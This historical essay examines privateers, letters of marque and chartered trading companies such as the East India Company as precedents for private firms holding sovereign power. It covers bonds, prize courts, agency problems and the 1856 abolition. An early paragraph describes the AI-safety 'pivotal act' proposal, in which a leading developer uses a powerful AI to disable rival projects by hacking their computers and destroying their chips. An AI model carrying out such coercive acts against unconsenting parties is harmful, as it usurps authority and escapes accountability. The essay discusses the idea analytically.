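# Chartered companies and privateers as precedents for private companies wielding sovereign power

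## Charters, letters of marque and the question about AI companies

For about six centuries before 1900, European rulers, and later the United States, let private people do things that only a state may do today. Shipowners with a government licence, called a letter of marque, captured enemy merchant ships and lived off the proceeds. Trading companies chartered by a ruler or a legislature raised armies, signed treaties and collected taxes, and one of them, the English East India Company, came to rule much of India. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson 1994) dates the end of the practice to about 1900, by which time states owned the means of violence and alone decided how to use them.

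Some writers on AI safety have argued that the first developer to gain a decisive lead, with a system powerful enough to act on the world and safe enough to take orders, should use it to shut down every other project that might build a dangerous system. AI safety writers call this a pivotal act, and the means they have discussed include breaking into competitors' computers and destroying the chips on which AI systems run. The developer would probably be a private company, and the people it acted against would never have agreed to its authority. States have put force into private hands many times before, and what happened then bears on this proposal.

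### Sovereign powers

Sovereign powers are those that a modern state normally reserves to itself: making war and peace, taxing, judging, coining money and governing people. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) describes the period from 1500 to 1800 as one of layered sovereignty, in which ship captains, trading companies, towns and garrison commanders all held some public authority, and it was often unclear who had final authority. This was quite different from the theory of the French jurist Jean Bodin, who wrote in 1576 that such powers belong to the prince alone, and that a power he can share with his subjects is no mark of sovereignty.

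Srivastava adopts the reading that Bodin and later Thomas Hobbes were prescribing a cure for this confusion rather than describing what they saw around them. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch legal theorist, called sovereignty indivisible but also allowed that a people choosing a king might give him some powers and keep others. (Grotius worked as a lawyer for the Dutch East India Company, which had an interest in the matter.) Many contemporaries therefore found it unremarkable for a ruler to give merchants the right to make war.

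### Tolerated, licensed and chartered force

Cases of private violence in this period can usefully be distinguished by which document, if any, the ruler had signed.

Rulers sometimes tolerated raiders without giving them written authority. For over a century, English kings ignored the piracy of the Cinque Ports, a group of harbour towns on the Channel coast that included Dover and Hastings. Thomson guesses that raiding kept their sailors in practice for the king's wars. England made piracy high treason in 1413, after the raids had grown worse, but well-born people kept investing in it. A raider whom the ruler merely tolerated had no document to show and depended on the ruler's mood. Walter Raleigh kept attacking Spanish America after England had made peace with Spain because, on Thomson's account, he assumed that the Crown would secretly allow it, but the Crown executed him in 1618.

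A letter of marque is a state's written commission allowing a private ship to capture enemy vessels and goods. A privateer is a privately owned warship, or its captain, acting under such a commission. Without the commission, the same acts are piracy. A pirate acts on his own authority and for his own ends, while a state answers for what a privateer does. Naval warships could stop a privateer and inspect his papers. People regarded privateers as heroic and pirates as thieves and vagabonds, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Letters of marque*. A captured ship or cargo is called a prize, and it becomes the captor's property only when a court condemns it, meaning the court rules the capture lawful.

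The letter of marque began as a remedy for robbery in peacetime. If a Frenchman plundered an Englishman's ship, the English king could authorise the victim to take goods of equal value from any French ship he met, on the old theory that a group answers for the wrongs of each of its members. Countries had no permanent embassies to settle such quarrels. The privateer's commission was a separate instrument for wartime, which let the holder attack enemy trade in general and keep a share of what he captured as pay. The distinction blurred because both sides in any war claimed to be the injured party and called their attacks reprisals.

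Henry III of England issued the first privateering commissions in 1243 and took half the proceeds. The date of the first letter of marque is less certain. Royal Museums Greenwich gives 1293 and Thomson gives 1295. *War of words* (DeSantis, 2022) traces the earliest recorded use of the word "privateer" to 1664, when an official in Jamaica complained that calling the privateers in would be "a remote and hazardous expedient".

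A charter grants broader powers than a letter of marque. It is a grant from a ruler or legislature that creates a company and lists the company's privileges and powers. The chartered companies discussed here were privately owned trading companies with a monopoly and some sovereign powers. Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* describes them as hybrids, firms run for profit whose founding charters gave them powers of war, peace and rule. The Dutch East India Company had the power "to make war, conclude treaties, acquire territories and build fortresses" (quoted in Thomson). Historians call a company that governed, taxed and made war a company-state.

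A privateer could operate only while the king was at war, but a company with full powers could start its own war, negotiate the peace and then tax the people it had beaten. Its authority also continued in peacetime, and Srivastava notes that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the sovereign grants in the English company's charter.

Mercenaries were common, but they belong to neither history. Foreigners made up half of the Prussian army in the eighteenth century and a third of the French one, on Thomson's figures, and Britain used 18,000 mercenaries in the American War of Independence. *War and Privatization* (Feldman 2011) distinguishes between authorising war, which means deciding that there will be force and who will use it, and supplying war, which means carrying out the tasks. Mercenaries are left out because they supply war, fighting where the state that pays them tells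 them to. The same is true of a modern military contractor working under a government's command.

Privateers only partly fit this scheme. The state chose the enemy, but the captain chose which ships to chase, and his pay was whatever he caught. The chartered company both decided on wars and fought them. For the question about AI companies, how much of the decision is left to private parties matters more than whether the state employs the people holding the weapons.

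### The agency problem

Anyone who delegates a task faces an agency problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of making someone serve your aims when you cannot observe or easily punish what he does. Distance made the problem severe for the East India Company, since a one-way voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months.

If the Company's governor in Bengal wrote to London to ask whether he should fight a neighbouring ruler, his letter would take five months to arrive and the answer another five, even if the directors replied on the day they read it. By then the ruler might have attacked, died or come to terms with the French. In practice the governor had to decide for himself and explain afterwards, and the directors had to rely on his explanation and those of his colleagues. Srivastava, summarising the research for the online magazine ProMarket, writes that the delay left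 the Company's administrators with "immense discretion" in dealing with other powers.

There were two agency problems here. Crown and Parliament had to rely on the directors in London, and the directors had to rely on employees on the other side of the world. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, studied the second problem. The Company's employees traded on its behalf and also used its resources to trade for themselves. Hejeebu finds that this private trade and the threat of dismissal together made their contracts work, because the trade gave employees something valuable to lose. Salaries and the bonds that recruits posted before they started did little.

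A bond is a sum pledged in advance and forfeited if the licensed party breaks its instructions, and governments usually required one from privateers as well. Hejeebu's result concerns employees of a trading company, so it does not settle whether bonds worked at sea, but it gives some reason to doubt that a bond alone will keep a distant agent honest when he can gain far more than its value by cheating.

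Privateering had the same problem in a simpler form. No official sailed with the captain to check whether the ship he stopped belonged to the enemy, and his crew, who would share in the prize, had a reason to say it did.

### Why rulers delegated anyway

Thomson argues that early modern rulers turned to private violence largely because they lacked the revenue to pay for what they wanted done. A privateer cost the king almost nothing. When Henry VIII went to war with France and Scotland, he licensed his subjects to fit out ships "at their own costs and charges" (*English Letter of Marque Against Scotland and France*, dated 1543). Thomson, who dates Henry's blanket authorisation to 1544, adds that the king let privateers keep everything they seized. Earlier rules had made them less keen by requiring them to share their prizes with several public officials.

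Navies were small as well. In England privateers supplemented the royal fleet, whereas in France, according to Thomson, they were the navy. The United States relied on them heavily in the War of Independence, commissioning more than 2,500 privateers, which took 2,300 prizes from the British. The new government could not have built a fleet on that scale in time.

Investors put up the money that the state did not, partly for the chance of an enormous return. Thomson reports that one of Francis Drake's expeditions against the Spanish returned 47 to 1 to its backers, who included Elizabeth I. Hardly any voyage paid that well, but a few large wins were enough to attract investors. Merchants in the French Atlantic ports also invested in privateering because the wars between 1689 and 1713 disrupted their normal trade and left them little else to invest in.

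Overseas trade and settlement required more capital over a longer period, which chartered companies supplied. Many governments wanted to found colonies, but most could not afford to. A chartered company paid for its own ships, forts and soldiers out of its shareholders' money and its trading profits, and the shareholders took the loss if the venture failed. Srivastava quotes a description of the bargain as commerce and conquest "without direct government finance or control". Rulers avoided the expense but left the decisions to the companies.

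Thomson finds another, less respectable motive, which we would now call plausible deniability. From around 1600, a ruler could claim a share of the profits if a private expedition succeeded, and disclaim responsibility for it as a private affair if it provoked another state. This conflicts with the legal definition of a privateer, who differed from a pirate only because a state accepted responsibility for him. Rulers seem to have wanted to authorize privateers without answering for them, and they could often do so while the line between public and private stayed blurred.

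### The main dates

The histories of privateering and of company rule overlap for more than two centuries. These are the dates to keep in mind:

- **1243:** Henry III issues the first English privateering commissions.
- **1600:** The English East India Company receives its charter. The Dutch company follows early in the same century.
- **1670:** Charles II signs the charter of the Hudson's Bay Company, which will trade and govern in North America, on 2 May.
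- **1765:** The Mughal emperor grants the English company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company begins to tax some ten million Bengalis, about twice the population of England.
- **1856:** European powers agree to abolish privateering.
- **1858:** The British government takes over the administration of India from the Company, which survives as a legal shell until 1874.
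- **1870:** By this year, on Thomson's reckoning, the trading company with sovereign powers is defunct as an institution. Phillips and Sharman carry the story into the twentieth century, because European governments chartered several more companies in the late nineteenth and kept them on a shorter leash.
- **August 2026:** President Trump orders a programme in which vetted American companies will carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) places every operation under federal control. In mid-October the government was still moving to staff the programme's leadership, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that it had yet to settle how to pay the companies or what protections to give them.

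## How a privateering licence worked, 1243 to 1815

### From reprisal to the wartime commission

The medieval letter of marque licensed a merchant who had been robbed to recover his loss. It seems to have begun among the merchants of the Italian city-states, according to Nicholas Ross in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic* (2012). An unpaid debt or a theft could justify a letter. The ruler limited whom the holder could attack and for what. The economist Alexander Tabarrok, in his essay *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers* (2007), calls the aim restitution rather than revenge.

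The wartime commissions that Henry III first issued in 1243 did not require the holder to have a grievance, as the older letters of marque did. Over the following centuries they replaced the older letters and took over their name. By the eighteenth century, a shipowner who had lost nothing to the French could obtain a letter of marque against French shipping in general.

The founders of the United States wrote the old wording into their Constitution. Article I, section 8 gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", listed immediately after the power to declare war. When Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, it authorised the President to issue "letters of marque and general reprisal" against British ships and goods, and applicants did not have to show that Britain had harmed them.

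*Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering* (Hillmann and Gathmann, 2010), following the historian David Starkey, describes two ways shipowners used the wartime licence. Some sent out a private man-of-war, a strongly built ship with many guns and a large crew. The crew usually earned no wages and lived on their shares of what they captured. Other owners put extra guns on a merchant ship, loaded her with cargo, paid the sailors wages and captured other ships only when the chance arose.

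The value of a licence depended on the state's share of the prizes. Early in the eighteenth century the English Crown claimed up to a third of each prize, and captors also had to pay customs duties and court charges. Parliament gave up the Crown's share in the Prize Act of 1708, leaving the captors everything after duties and fees. Hillmann and Gathmann find no sign that the British government regulated how captors divided the proceeds, although the French government did. Owners and crew often took half each.

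### From application to auction

On 26 June 1812, eight days after declaring war, Congress set out the American version of the system in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. The act drew on centuries of European practice and is short enough to follow from beginning to end.

The owners first applied in writing to the Secretary of State, giving the ship's name, tonnage and armament, the name and home of every owner, and the number of men they planned to carry. Then they and the captain gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the crew exceeded 150. At least two sureties with no stake in the ship had to promise to pay if the owners did not. The bond required the owners and captain to obey American law, treaties and instructions, pay for any unlawful damage, and return the commission if the President revoked it, which he could do at will.

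A typical privateer cost about $25,000 to fit out, according to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, so the smaller bond came to a fifth of the investment. They point out that the ship also served as security, because a court could sell her to pay a judgment. This made the owners' exposure a good deal larger than the bond alone. (The White House order of August 2026 on private cyber operations brings the bond back.)

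When the captain gave his bond, the customs collector handed him the President's written instructions. One surviving set, which James Monroe signed as Secretary of State, went to Captain George Taylor of the ship Amiable. Owners usually added their own orders about where to hunt. In 1746 the owners of the Southwell, a Bristol privateer, told their captain to cruise between 45 and 49 degrees north, as close to the French coast as wind and safety allowed.

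Nobody from the government sailed with the captain, so Congress made him keep a journal. He had to record each day's events, every ship he met, and every prize, with its likely value and what he did with it. When he reached an American port, he swore to the journal and handed it to the customs collector, who sent an officer aboard to count the men and guns. The ship could not leave again until this was done. Naval officers at sea and American consuls in foreign ports could also demand to see the journal. A captain who falsified it could lose his commission and had to pay $1,000, half of it to the informer. These rules were a serious attempt to deal with the agency problem, but the captain still wrote the record himself, and the most likely informers were sailors who shared in his prizes.

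After capturing a ship, a privateer put a few crew members aboard and sent the prize to an American or friendly port. Nobody could sell or disturb the cargo (sailors called this "breaking bulk") until a court had ruled. The captor had to prove that an enemy owned the property. His main evidence was the ship's register, cargo lists and clearance certificates from its last port, all found on board. The court also questioned the captured ship's officers, crew and passengers. The 1812 Act had no rule about these papers, but a captor who lost them lost his best evidence. Captain Kidd was hanged in 1701, still insisting that missing papers would have cleared him.

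The case then went to a federal district court sitting as a prize court. The captured ship did not have to be present, and U.S. Reports' *Practice in Prize Causes* lists precedents for ruling on prizes that had sunk or lay in a neutral country. If the judge condemned the ship, it belonged to the captors. If they had taken it without just cause, he could order them to return all or part of the property. If they had also acted without probable cause or otherwise unreasonably, he could add damages and costs. The privateer's captain and owners were liable for these, as was the privateering ship itself.

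Tabarrok finds the courts surprisingly fair to the enemy. He cites a court that ruled against the first two American captures of the war because the British skippers had not had a chance to learn that it had begun. This is only one example, and an American judge lost little by being generous in the first weeks.

Under a further Act of January 1813, the district marshal sold condemned prizes at public auction within sixty days. Two per cent of the net proceeds went to a fund for wounded privateersmen and for the widows and orphans of the dead. The owners and crew divided the rest as they had agreed in writing. If they had no written agreement, the owners took half and the officers and crew took the other half.

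### One capture with two endings

In an invented example, the owners of the Heron, a Baltimore privateer with a hundred men aboard, spend $25,000 fitting her out and post a $5,000 bond. She captures a British brig loaded with sugar. A court condemns the ship and cargo, which sell at auction for $60,000.

Duties, taxes and auctioneers' fees take about half, the usual proportion according to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh. That leaves $30,000. The fund for widows and the wounded takes $600, and the owners and the crew split the rest equally, with $14,700 going to each group.

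Suppose the crew's half is split into 270 shares, as it was on the Baltimore privateer Comet. Each share is worth about $54. The captain holds 16 shares and receives $871, an able seaman holds two and receives $109, and a novice holds one and receives $54. The able seaman could earn about $30 a month elsewhere, so he has made more than three months' pay from one capture. The owners still have the ship, but they have recovered less than 60 per cent of their outlay and need another prize to recover the rest.

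Now suppose the brig and the sugar turn out to belong to a Swedish merchant, a neutral. The court orders the Heron's owners to return them. If the captain had reasonable grounds for suspicion, the owners owe no damages and lose perhaps $1,000 in time and legal fees. If he had none, the court can also make them pay for the harm. Say the sugar lost $6,000 of its value while the captors held it, and the merchant spent $2,000 getting his property back. The owners could then lose $9,000 in all.

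| Court's ruling | Owners | Able seaman |
|---|---|---|
| Brig condemned | gain $14,700 | gains $109 |
| Brig returned, captain had probable cause | lose $1,000 | gains nothing |
| Brig returned, no probable cause | lose $9,000 | gains nothing |

Let p be the probability that the court will condemn the ship. If the owners expect to pay damages whenever they lose, a capture is worth making when p × $14,700 is greater than (1 − p) × $9,000, or when p is above 38 per cent. If they expect only to give the ship back, losing costs them $1,000 instead of $9,000, and the threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

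The lower figure is closer to what a captain faced when he stopped a ship with doubtful papers, because the doubt gave him probable cause. The rules gave him a strong reason to let an obvious neutral go, but much less reason to pass up a doubtful ship. The dollar amounts are invented, but the gap between the thresholds comes from the Act, which excused a captor from damages if he had made an honest and reasonable mistake.

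The seamen had even less to lose. Congress made the owners, the captain and the ship liable for damages, but not the ordinary crew, even though they were the ones who boarded the other ship. Crew members could face a court martial for crimes on board, as naval sailors could, but they lost only their time if a capture was wrongful.

### The Amiable Nancy

Around 4 November 1814, the American privateer Scourge stopped the Amiable Nancy, a schooner from neutral Haiti carrying corn, in the Caribbean. Within ten minutes of boarding, the privateer's captain of marines had checked the schooner's papers and told the lieutenant in charge that they were in order. The boarding party still robbed the schooner for two hours while the lieutenant looked on. They broke open trunks, knocked down the supercargo (the owner's agent, who travelled with the cargo) and took money, clothes and the ship's papers.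 When the schooner reached Antigua, a British warship seized her because she had no papers, and the supercargo paid $1,000 and court charges to get her back.

The Scourge's men never claimed the schooner as a prize, so they did not need a prize court. A judge heard of the robbery only because the victims went to New York and sued the privateer's owners for $15,000. The trial court awarded them more than $13,000, including legal fees.

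On appeal, the U.S. Circuit Court in New York confirmed in *The Amiable Nancy* (1817) that owners are liable when a crew exceeds its authority and commits an outrage. But the judges cut the award to $2,879.64, plus $750 for the victims' lawyers. The victims then appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where Justice Joseph Story added $774.21 and interest in *The Amiable Nancy* (1818).

Story called the episode a "gross and wanton outrage" and suggested that punitive damages might be proper against the men who committed it. The privateer's owners had neither ordered it nor known of it, so he held them liable only for the actual losses and injuries. He refused $3,500 for the profits of the interrupted voyage as too speculative. He also refused to reimburse the $1,000 paid at Antigua. He did not believe a British court would have condemned a ship merely for lacking papers, so he thought the supercargo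 should have fought the case.

He ruled out punitive damages because the government had chosen to use privateers knowing that some would misbehave. In his view, the courts should not "defeat the policy of the government" by imposing more liability on the trade than justice required.

The owners paid about $3,650, plus interest, costs and lawyers' fees, more than three years after the robbery. The $3,650 was roughly a quarter of what the victims had asked for, and less than the smaller of the two bonds. The supercargo had to collect evidence in Antigua and Haiti and attend the trial in New York, so a victim with less money or persistence would probably have recovered nothing. The case would have given owners some reason to choose their lieutenants more carefully, but little reason to stay out of privateering.

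### How much damage privateers did

Privateers could get to sea quickly. The Comet received its commission eleven days after the United States declared war on Britain in 1812, and took its first prize on 26 July, less than six weeks after the declaration. The American government had few warships of its own to send. Ross cites an estimate that its navy had 16 ships that July, while Britain had 98 warships in the Americas and 555 elsewhere.

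The United States licensed more than 600 privateers during the war, according to *True Publick and Notorious* (2026), but only 27 per cent of them made more than one cruise. Many were lost or came home with nothing, and their owners were reluctant to try again. Successful privateers could be very profitable, and the *Comet*'s owners made an estimated $220,000 from her.

Estimates of total captures differ by a factor of two. Tabarrok writes that the privateers captured or sank as many as 2,500 British ships and did about $40 million of damage. Ross reports two lower counts. The historian Wade Dudley found records of what became of 1,444 American prizes, and thought that another 1,000 to 1,500 might be missing. N. A. M. Rodger used the insurance records of Lloyd's of London and counted 1,175 ships for all American captures, not just those by privateers.

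Britain had about 20,600 merchant ships in 1812. Over the whole war, the Americans took fewer than 6 per cent of them by Rodger's count and about 12 per cent by Tabarrok's. The lower figure seems safer to me as a floor because it rests on insurance records, while Tabarrok's "as many as 2,500" is worded as a maximum.

Even losses of 6 per cent hurt Britain, and insurers charged high rates just for crossing the Irish Channel once many American privateers were cruising there. The historian Jerome Garitee, on whom Tabarrok and Ross both rely, believes these losses helped persuade Britain to make peace. That is plausible but hard to test, because Britain had also been fighting Napoleon for years and had other reasons to want the war over.

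Hillmann and Gathmann collected data on 2,483 British privateering cruises between 1689 and 1815, a random sample of ten per cent of all those commissioned, which implies a total of nearly 25,000. Almost 70 per cent of the prizes were French. The probability of taking a prize fell from 50 per cent during the American War of Independence to 10 per cent in the Napoleonic Wars, by which time British merchants could do better in ordinary trade. Hillmann and Gathmann still judge that British privateering did real harm to enemy commerce over the whole period.

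### The economists' defence and its limits

Several economists have concluded from this record that governments gave up a system that worked. Anderson and Gifford (1991), in *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power*, present privateering as a case of private firms supplying national defence, which textbooks treat as something only a government can provide. Privateering was cheap and sometimes made governments money. They argue that it also wasted less than ordinary naval war, because a privateer tried not to damage a prize he wanted to sell, and the ship went on carrying goods under its new owner.

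Tabarrok defends privateering for its incentives. Captain and crew earned more when they captured more, and owners gave bonus shares to the first man to sight a prize and the first to board one. Sailors could sell some of their shares in advance, but contracts usually capped such sales at about half, so that every man still had a reason to fight. In 1814 New York's legislature tried to attract more money by letting privateering associations incorporate. *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) treats that law as an early use of company law for national defence.

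Some admirers want the system back. In *Letter Of Marque*, the blogger Matt (2010), who reprinted Anderson and Gifford's conclusions, argues that a modern licence would keep military companies in line, because any company that broke its terms would instantly become a criminal organisation. The Amiable Nancy case casts doubt on this view. The Scourge's men robbed a ship just after their own officer had told them it was neutral. The Scourge's owners said in their defence that some of the crew had been punished, but the victims obtained a civil judgment for a few thousand dollars.

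The economists' case is strongest for damaging the enemy's trade. Ross lists four things a country might want from its naval forces: helping to invade the enemy, defending against invasion, protecting its own trade and damaging the enemy's trade. Privateers did the last and very little of the others, because they made money only by capturing merchant ships. They generally avoided warships, which carried many guns and little worth selling.

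In its wars before 1812, the United States had to rely on its navy because privateers had little worth capturing. Congress authorised privateers in the undeclared naval war with France that began in 1798, but the British had already driven most French merchant ships from the sea, and American privateers captured no French vessels. The navy also had to fight the North African states that preyed on American shipping, since they had few merchant ships to take. During the War of 1812 the government built its own warships for the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain, where the task was to attack or defend Canada and the northern frontier.

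Naval officers had private motives too. Ross describes Lieutenant William Henry Allen of the USS Argus, who tried to bring in prizes when his orders were to destroy them, which weakened his crew so much that he lost his ship. But Allen was disobeying orders, while a privateer captain who passed up a militarily useful target for a richer one was following the incentive his licence gave him.

Even in commerce raiding, the most profitable choice for a captain was not always the best one for the state. A privateer who was short of men or far from port could release a captured ship in return for a promise of ransom. The Comet's captain did this at least four times, for $5,000 each. He kept his crew together and could continue raiding, but the British ships could continue trading. Captains could also release captured sailors to save the cost of feeding them, which left those sailors free to sail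 for Britain again.

Congress tried to correct this by changing what privateers could earn. It banned ransoms in 1813 and raised the bounty for each prisoner from $20 in 1812 to $25 in 1813 and $100 in 1814. In March 1813 it also offered any privateer who burned, sank or destroyed an armed British ship half her value. This last offer again made it hard to verify what privateers had done at sea. A captain who claimed to have sunk an enemy in mid-Atlantic had no prize to show the court, only his word and his journal. The Independent Institute, summarising Tabarrok's essay, calls the policy fatal for this reason.

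Tabarrok compares privateering to piece-rate pay in a factory, which works well when the employer can count the output and wants only that output. A navy cost far more, but a government could order naval captains to escort a convoy one month and blockade a port the next without setting a price for each task.

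## How privateering was abused and abolished, 1695 to 1907

### Kidd and the missing condemnation

A letter of marque kept a captain within the law only if he took his captures to a court. William Kidd was the most famous captain who failed to do so. In 1695, while England was at war with France, the Crown commissioned him to hunt pirates and French ships in the Indian Ocean. His orders required him to keep an exact journal and to bring any pirate or French ship he captured before a court. A royal warrant gave the Crown a tenth of what he took from pirates and gave the rest to the syndicate that had paid for the voyage.

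The warrant listed the syndicate's members under unremarkable names such as Edmund Harrison and Samuel Newton. According to John Biddulph's history *The Pirates of Malabar*, these names concealed Lord Orford, Lord Somers and other nobles of the ruling Whig party. Orford headed the Admiralty and Somers the judiciary, so two of the ministers best placed to restrain a privateer had secretly invested in this one.

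Kidd sailed from Plymouth in May 1696 in a thirty-gun ship. He found few targets, lost much of his crew and faced threats of mutiny. In 1698 he captured the Quedagh Merchant, a 400-ton ship that Armenian merchants had hired and an Englishman commanded. She carried a French pass, a document asking French warships to let her go by, and Kidd claimed that this made her a lawful French prize.

The pass supported Kidd's case but didn't prove it, because merchants in Indian waters often carried passes from several countries and showed whichever was useful. Even if the capture was lawful, the cargo was not Kidd's until a prize court awarded it to him, and he sold much of it without going to one.

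Mughal officials held the English East India Company responsible for the conduct of English ships, so its merchants in India faced reprisals for Kidd's actions even though they had nothing to do with him. The medieval letter of marque had also rested on blaming people for what their countrymen did.

By the time Kidd came home, politicians in England were calling him a pirate. The Earl of Bellomont, a colonial governor who belonged to the syndicate, had Kidd arrested in Boston and sent to London. The printed record of the case, *The arraignment, tryal, and condemnation of Captain William Kidd*, lists six indictments for murder and piracy, which the court heard at the Old Bailey on 8 and 9 May 1701. Nine of his men stood trial for piracy at the same sessions.

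Kidd had no qualified counsel, and the only witnesses against him were two of his own crew. He had given Bellomont the French passes from the Quedagh Merchant and another ship, and the House of Commons had ordered them sent to the Admiralty for the trial. The prosecution suppressed the passes, according to EBSCO's *Captain Kidd Hanged*. Kidd was hanged on 23 May.

The passes might not have saved Kidd, since he had never asked a court to condemn the ship and the jury also convicted him of murdering one of his crew. But the case showed how little a licence protected its holder once he had embarrassed the people who issued it. Kidd's backers had strong reasons to disown him, and the Crown, which had licensed him, also controlled his evidence.

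### Robbery in the English Channel

Distance helps to explain Kidd's conduct, but privateers also robbed ships near England. In March 1759, during another war with France, the Admiralty announced in The London Gazette that it had received repeated complaints of piracy in the Channel. The victims came both from England and from countries taking no part in the war. The Admiralty blamed the crews of ships "being or pretending to be English Privateers", and a robbed merchant could not easily tell real privateers from impostors.

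The Admiralty tried to break up the crews. The London Gazette reported early that year that it had promised a pardon to any offender, except the ships' commanders, whose information convicted another. The Admiralty also arranged a special court session for crimes at sea, to open on 9 March.

Parliament then passed the *Naval Prize Act 1758*, usually called the Privateers Act of 1759. It blamed most of the robberies on a rule from earlier in the same war, which required the Admiralty to commission any shipowner who applied and posted the usual security, however small his vessel. From 1 June 1759 a privateer commissioned in Europe had to be of at least 100 tons, with ten carriage guns and forty men, though the Admiralty could still license a smaller vessel if it saw fit.

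A minimum size was a crude way to screen applicants, but it made some sense. The owner of a ship with ten guns had invested far more than the owner of an armed fishing boat, so he had more to lose if a court sold the ship to pay damages. A larger ship was also easier to identify and trace.

The Act let the Admiralty revoke any commission, but the revocation took effect only after a delay that depended on where the ship was. Once the Admiralty had notified the owners or their agents, the commission lapsed after twenty days if the ship was in the Channel, three months if in North America or the West Indies, and six months if in the East Indies. In the Channel it lapsed sooner if the captain had received written notice. A privateer in the East Indies could therefore lawfully keep capturing ships for six months after the government had withdrawn its permission.

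It is hard to tell how well the new rules worked. On 7 September 1759, the Admiralty was still complaining in The London Gazette that real or pretended privateers had robbed neutral ships. But the complaint covered robberies at various times during the war, some of which may have happened before the rules took effect in June.

### Commissions for sale in Baltimore

After 1810, new governments in Spain's rebelling American colonies began to issue letters of marque against Spanish shipping. Unlike the British Admiralty, they did not always know whom they had licensed. Many of the buyers were in the United States, which was at peace with Spain. Baltimore had been the centre of American privateering in the War of 1812, and when that war ended, its fast ships and experienced crews had no enemy shipping left to attack.

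Thomas Taylor, who had sailed as a privateer from Buenos Aires, returned to Baltimore in 1816 with commissions from the revolutionary government of Buenos Aires. He used three of them to buy and arm two old privateer ships, the Romp and the Orb, and to build a new one, the Fourth of July. The government's agents in the United States then signed more than a hundred further commissions in blank, and by 1819 a commission cost about $2,000 on average.

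A blank commission lacked most of the safeguards that Congress had imposed in 1812, including the owners' names and sureties. The government in Buenos Aires might not know who was sailing under its authority, and it was thousands of miles from the ports where these privateers sold their prizes. It also had little reason to refuse anyone who wanted to buy a commission, because the Spanish suffered the damage and the United States received the complaints.

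According to Head's *Privateers of the Americas*, more than a hundred vessels and thousands of people took part. The privateers sold their cargoes, which sometimes included enslaved people, from Baltimore, New Orleans, Galveston and Amelia Island off Florida. Ordinary Americans bought millions of dollars' worth of the goods. The ships did not need to be heavily armed. The Young Spartan, a Baltimore-built schooner notorious by 1818, had a single long gun, but Sea History (2020) notes that she could catch almost any merchant ship and escape from more heavily armed pursuers.

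American law already forbade arming a ship in an American port for a foreign state at war with a country friendly to the United States, but privateers could argue that a rebel government was not yet a state. In 1817 Congress closed this gap by extending the ban to ships serving any "colony, district, or people", and in 1818 it combined the neutrality rules into a single statute.

Revenue cutters, the armed ships of the customs service, then seized many privateers in port or on their way out, but many others got past. Spanish and Portuguese consuls sued in American courts to recover stolen property. The new laws had not ended the trade by 1820, when a committee of Baltimore citizens was still asking Congress to keep Americans out of it and to limit the ports that Latin American privateers could enter.

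### Privateersmen in peacetime

A government could cancel its privateering commissions when a war ended, but some of the men who had sailed under them turned to piracy. After the War of the Spanish Succession ended in 1713, piracy surged in the Caribbean and along the North American coast. Several well-known pirates of those years, probably including Edward Teach (Blackbeard), had served on privateers.

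Benjamin Franklin had commissioned three privateers as American minister to France, but in a 1782 essay he warned that privateersmen became robbers and highwaymen when peace came. Michael Crawford, a historian at the US Naval History and Heritage Command, describes this and other American objections in a 2015 essay. He quotes a warning, from one of the petitions that peace societies sent to Congress in 1819 and 1820, that men "who have plundered under the sanction of the laws, may continue to plunder".

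This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the piracy privateering caused. Navies also discharged thousands of sailors at the end of each war, and an unemployed naval gunner had the same skills and need for money as an unemployed privateer. Crawford notes that the peace societies repeated the arguments of the Federalists, the party that had opposed the War of 1812, so the societies were not neutral.

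Congress does not appear to have licensed privateers against Caribbean pirates after the War of 1812. The Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 2)* (2025) lists the occasions on which Congress authorised letters of marque, and none falls between 1815 and the Civil War. Neal (2025), in *Pirates, Privateers, and Cartels*, writes that Congress did license privateers against the pirates, and that many of them attacked neutral and American ships instead, but also dates the last formal American use of letters of marque to the War of 1812.

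### The bargain of 1856

Governments had known about these abuses for generations, and some had tried to abolish privateering by treaty. In 1785 the United States and Prussia agreed not to license privateers against each other. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, the American secretary of state, Timothy Pickering, wanted to remove the promise. The United States had a small navy and many merchant ships, so privateers were its main way to hurt a naval power.

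John Quincy Adams tried again as secretary of state in 1823. He proposed to Britain, France and Russia that they stop capturing merchant ships in wartime, whether with privateers or with their navies. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not agree without Britain. Britain had the world's strongest navy and did not want to give up the captures its warships made.

When Britain and France prepared to fight Russia together in the Crimean War, they had different rules about neutral trade. The British traditionally seized enemy goods on neutral ships, and the French seized neutral goods on enemy ships. Each gave up its own practice for the duration of the war. The allies also announced that they would not use privateers. Britain hoped this would persuade the United States not to let Russian privateers recruit American sailors or use American ports.

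In *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us* (2014), the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer explains why Britain made the arrangement permanent. In 1856 war between Britain and the United States seemed close, and privateers would have been central to the American war effort. The British government was willing to accept the new neutral rights permanently if the United States accepted a ban on privateering. Britain told France about the idea, and France proposed a general treaty at the Paris congress that was ending the Crimean War.

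Britain had to give up something it valued. On 11 April the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, asked his French counterpart, Count Walewski, for the draft so that he could send it to the prime minister that evening. "We must be careful about words," he wrote, because all the English lawyers opposed making the principle permanent. Five days later Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the Declaration of Paris, which had four articles:

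1. Privateering is abolished.
2. Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe from capture, unless they are contraband (arms and other war supplies).
3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship are also safe, with the same exception.
4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading country has enough ships there to make it effective.

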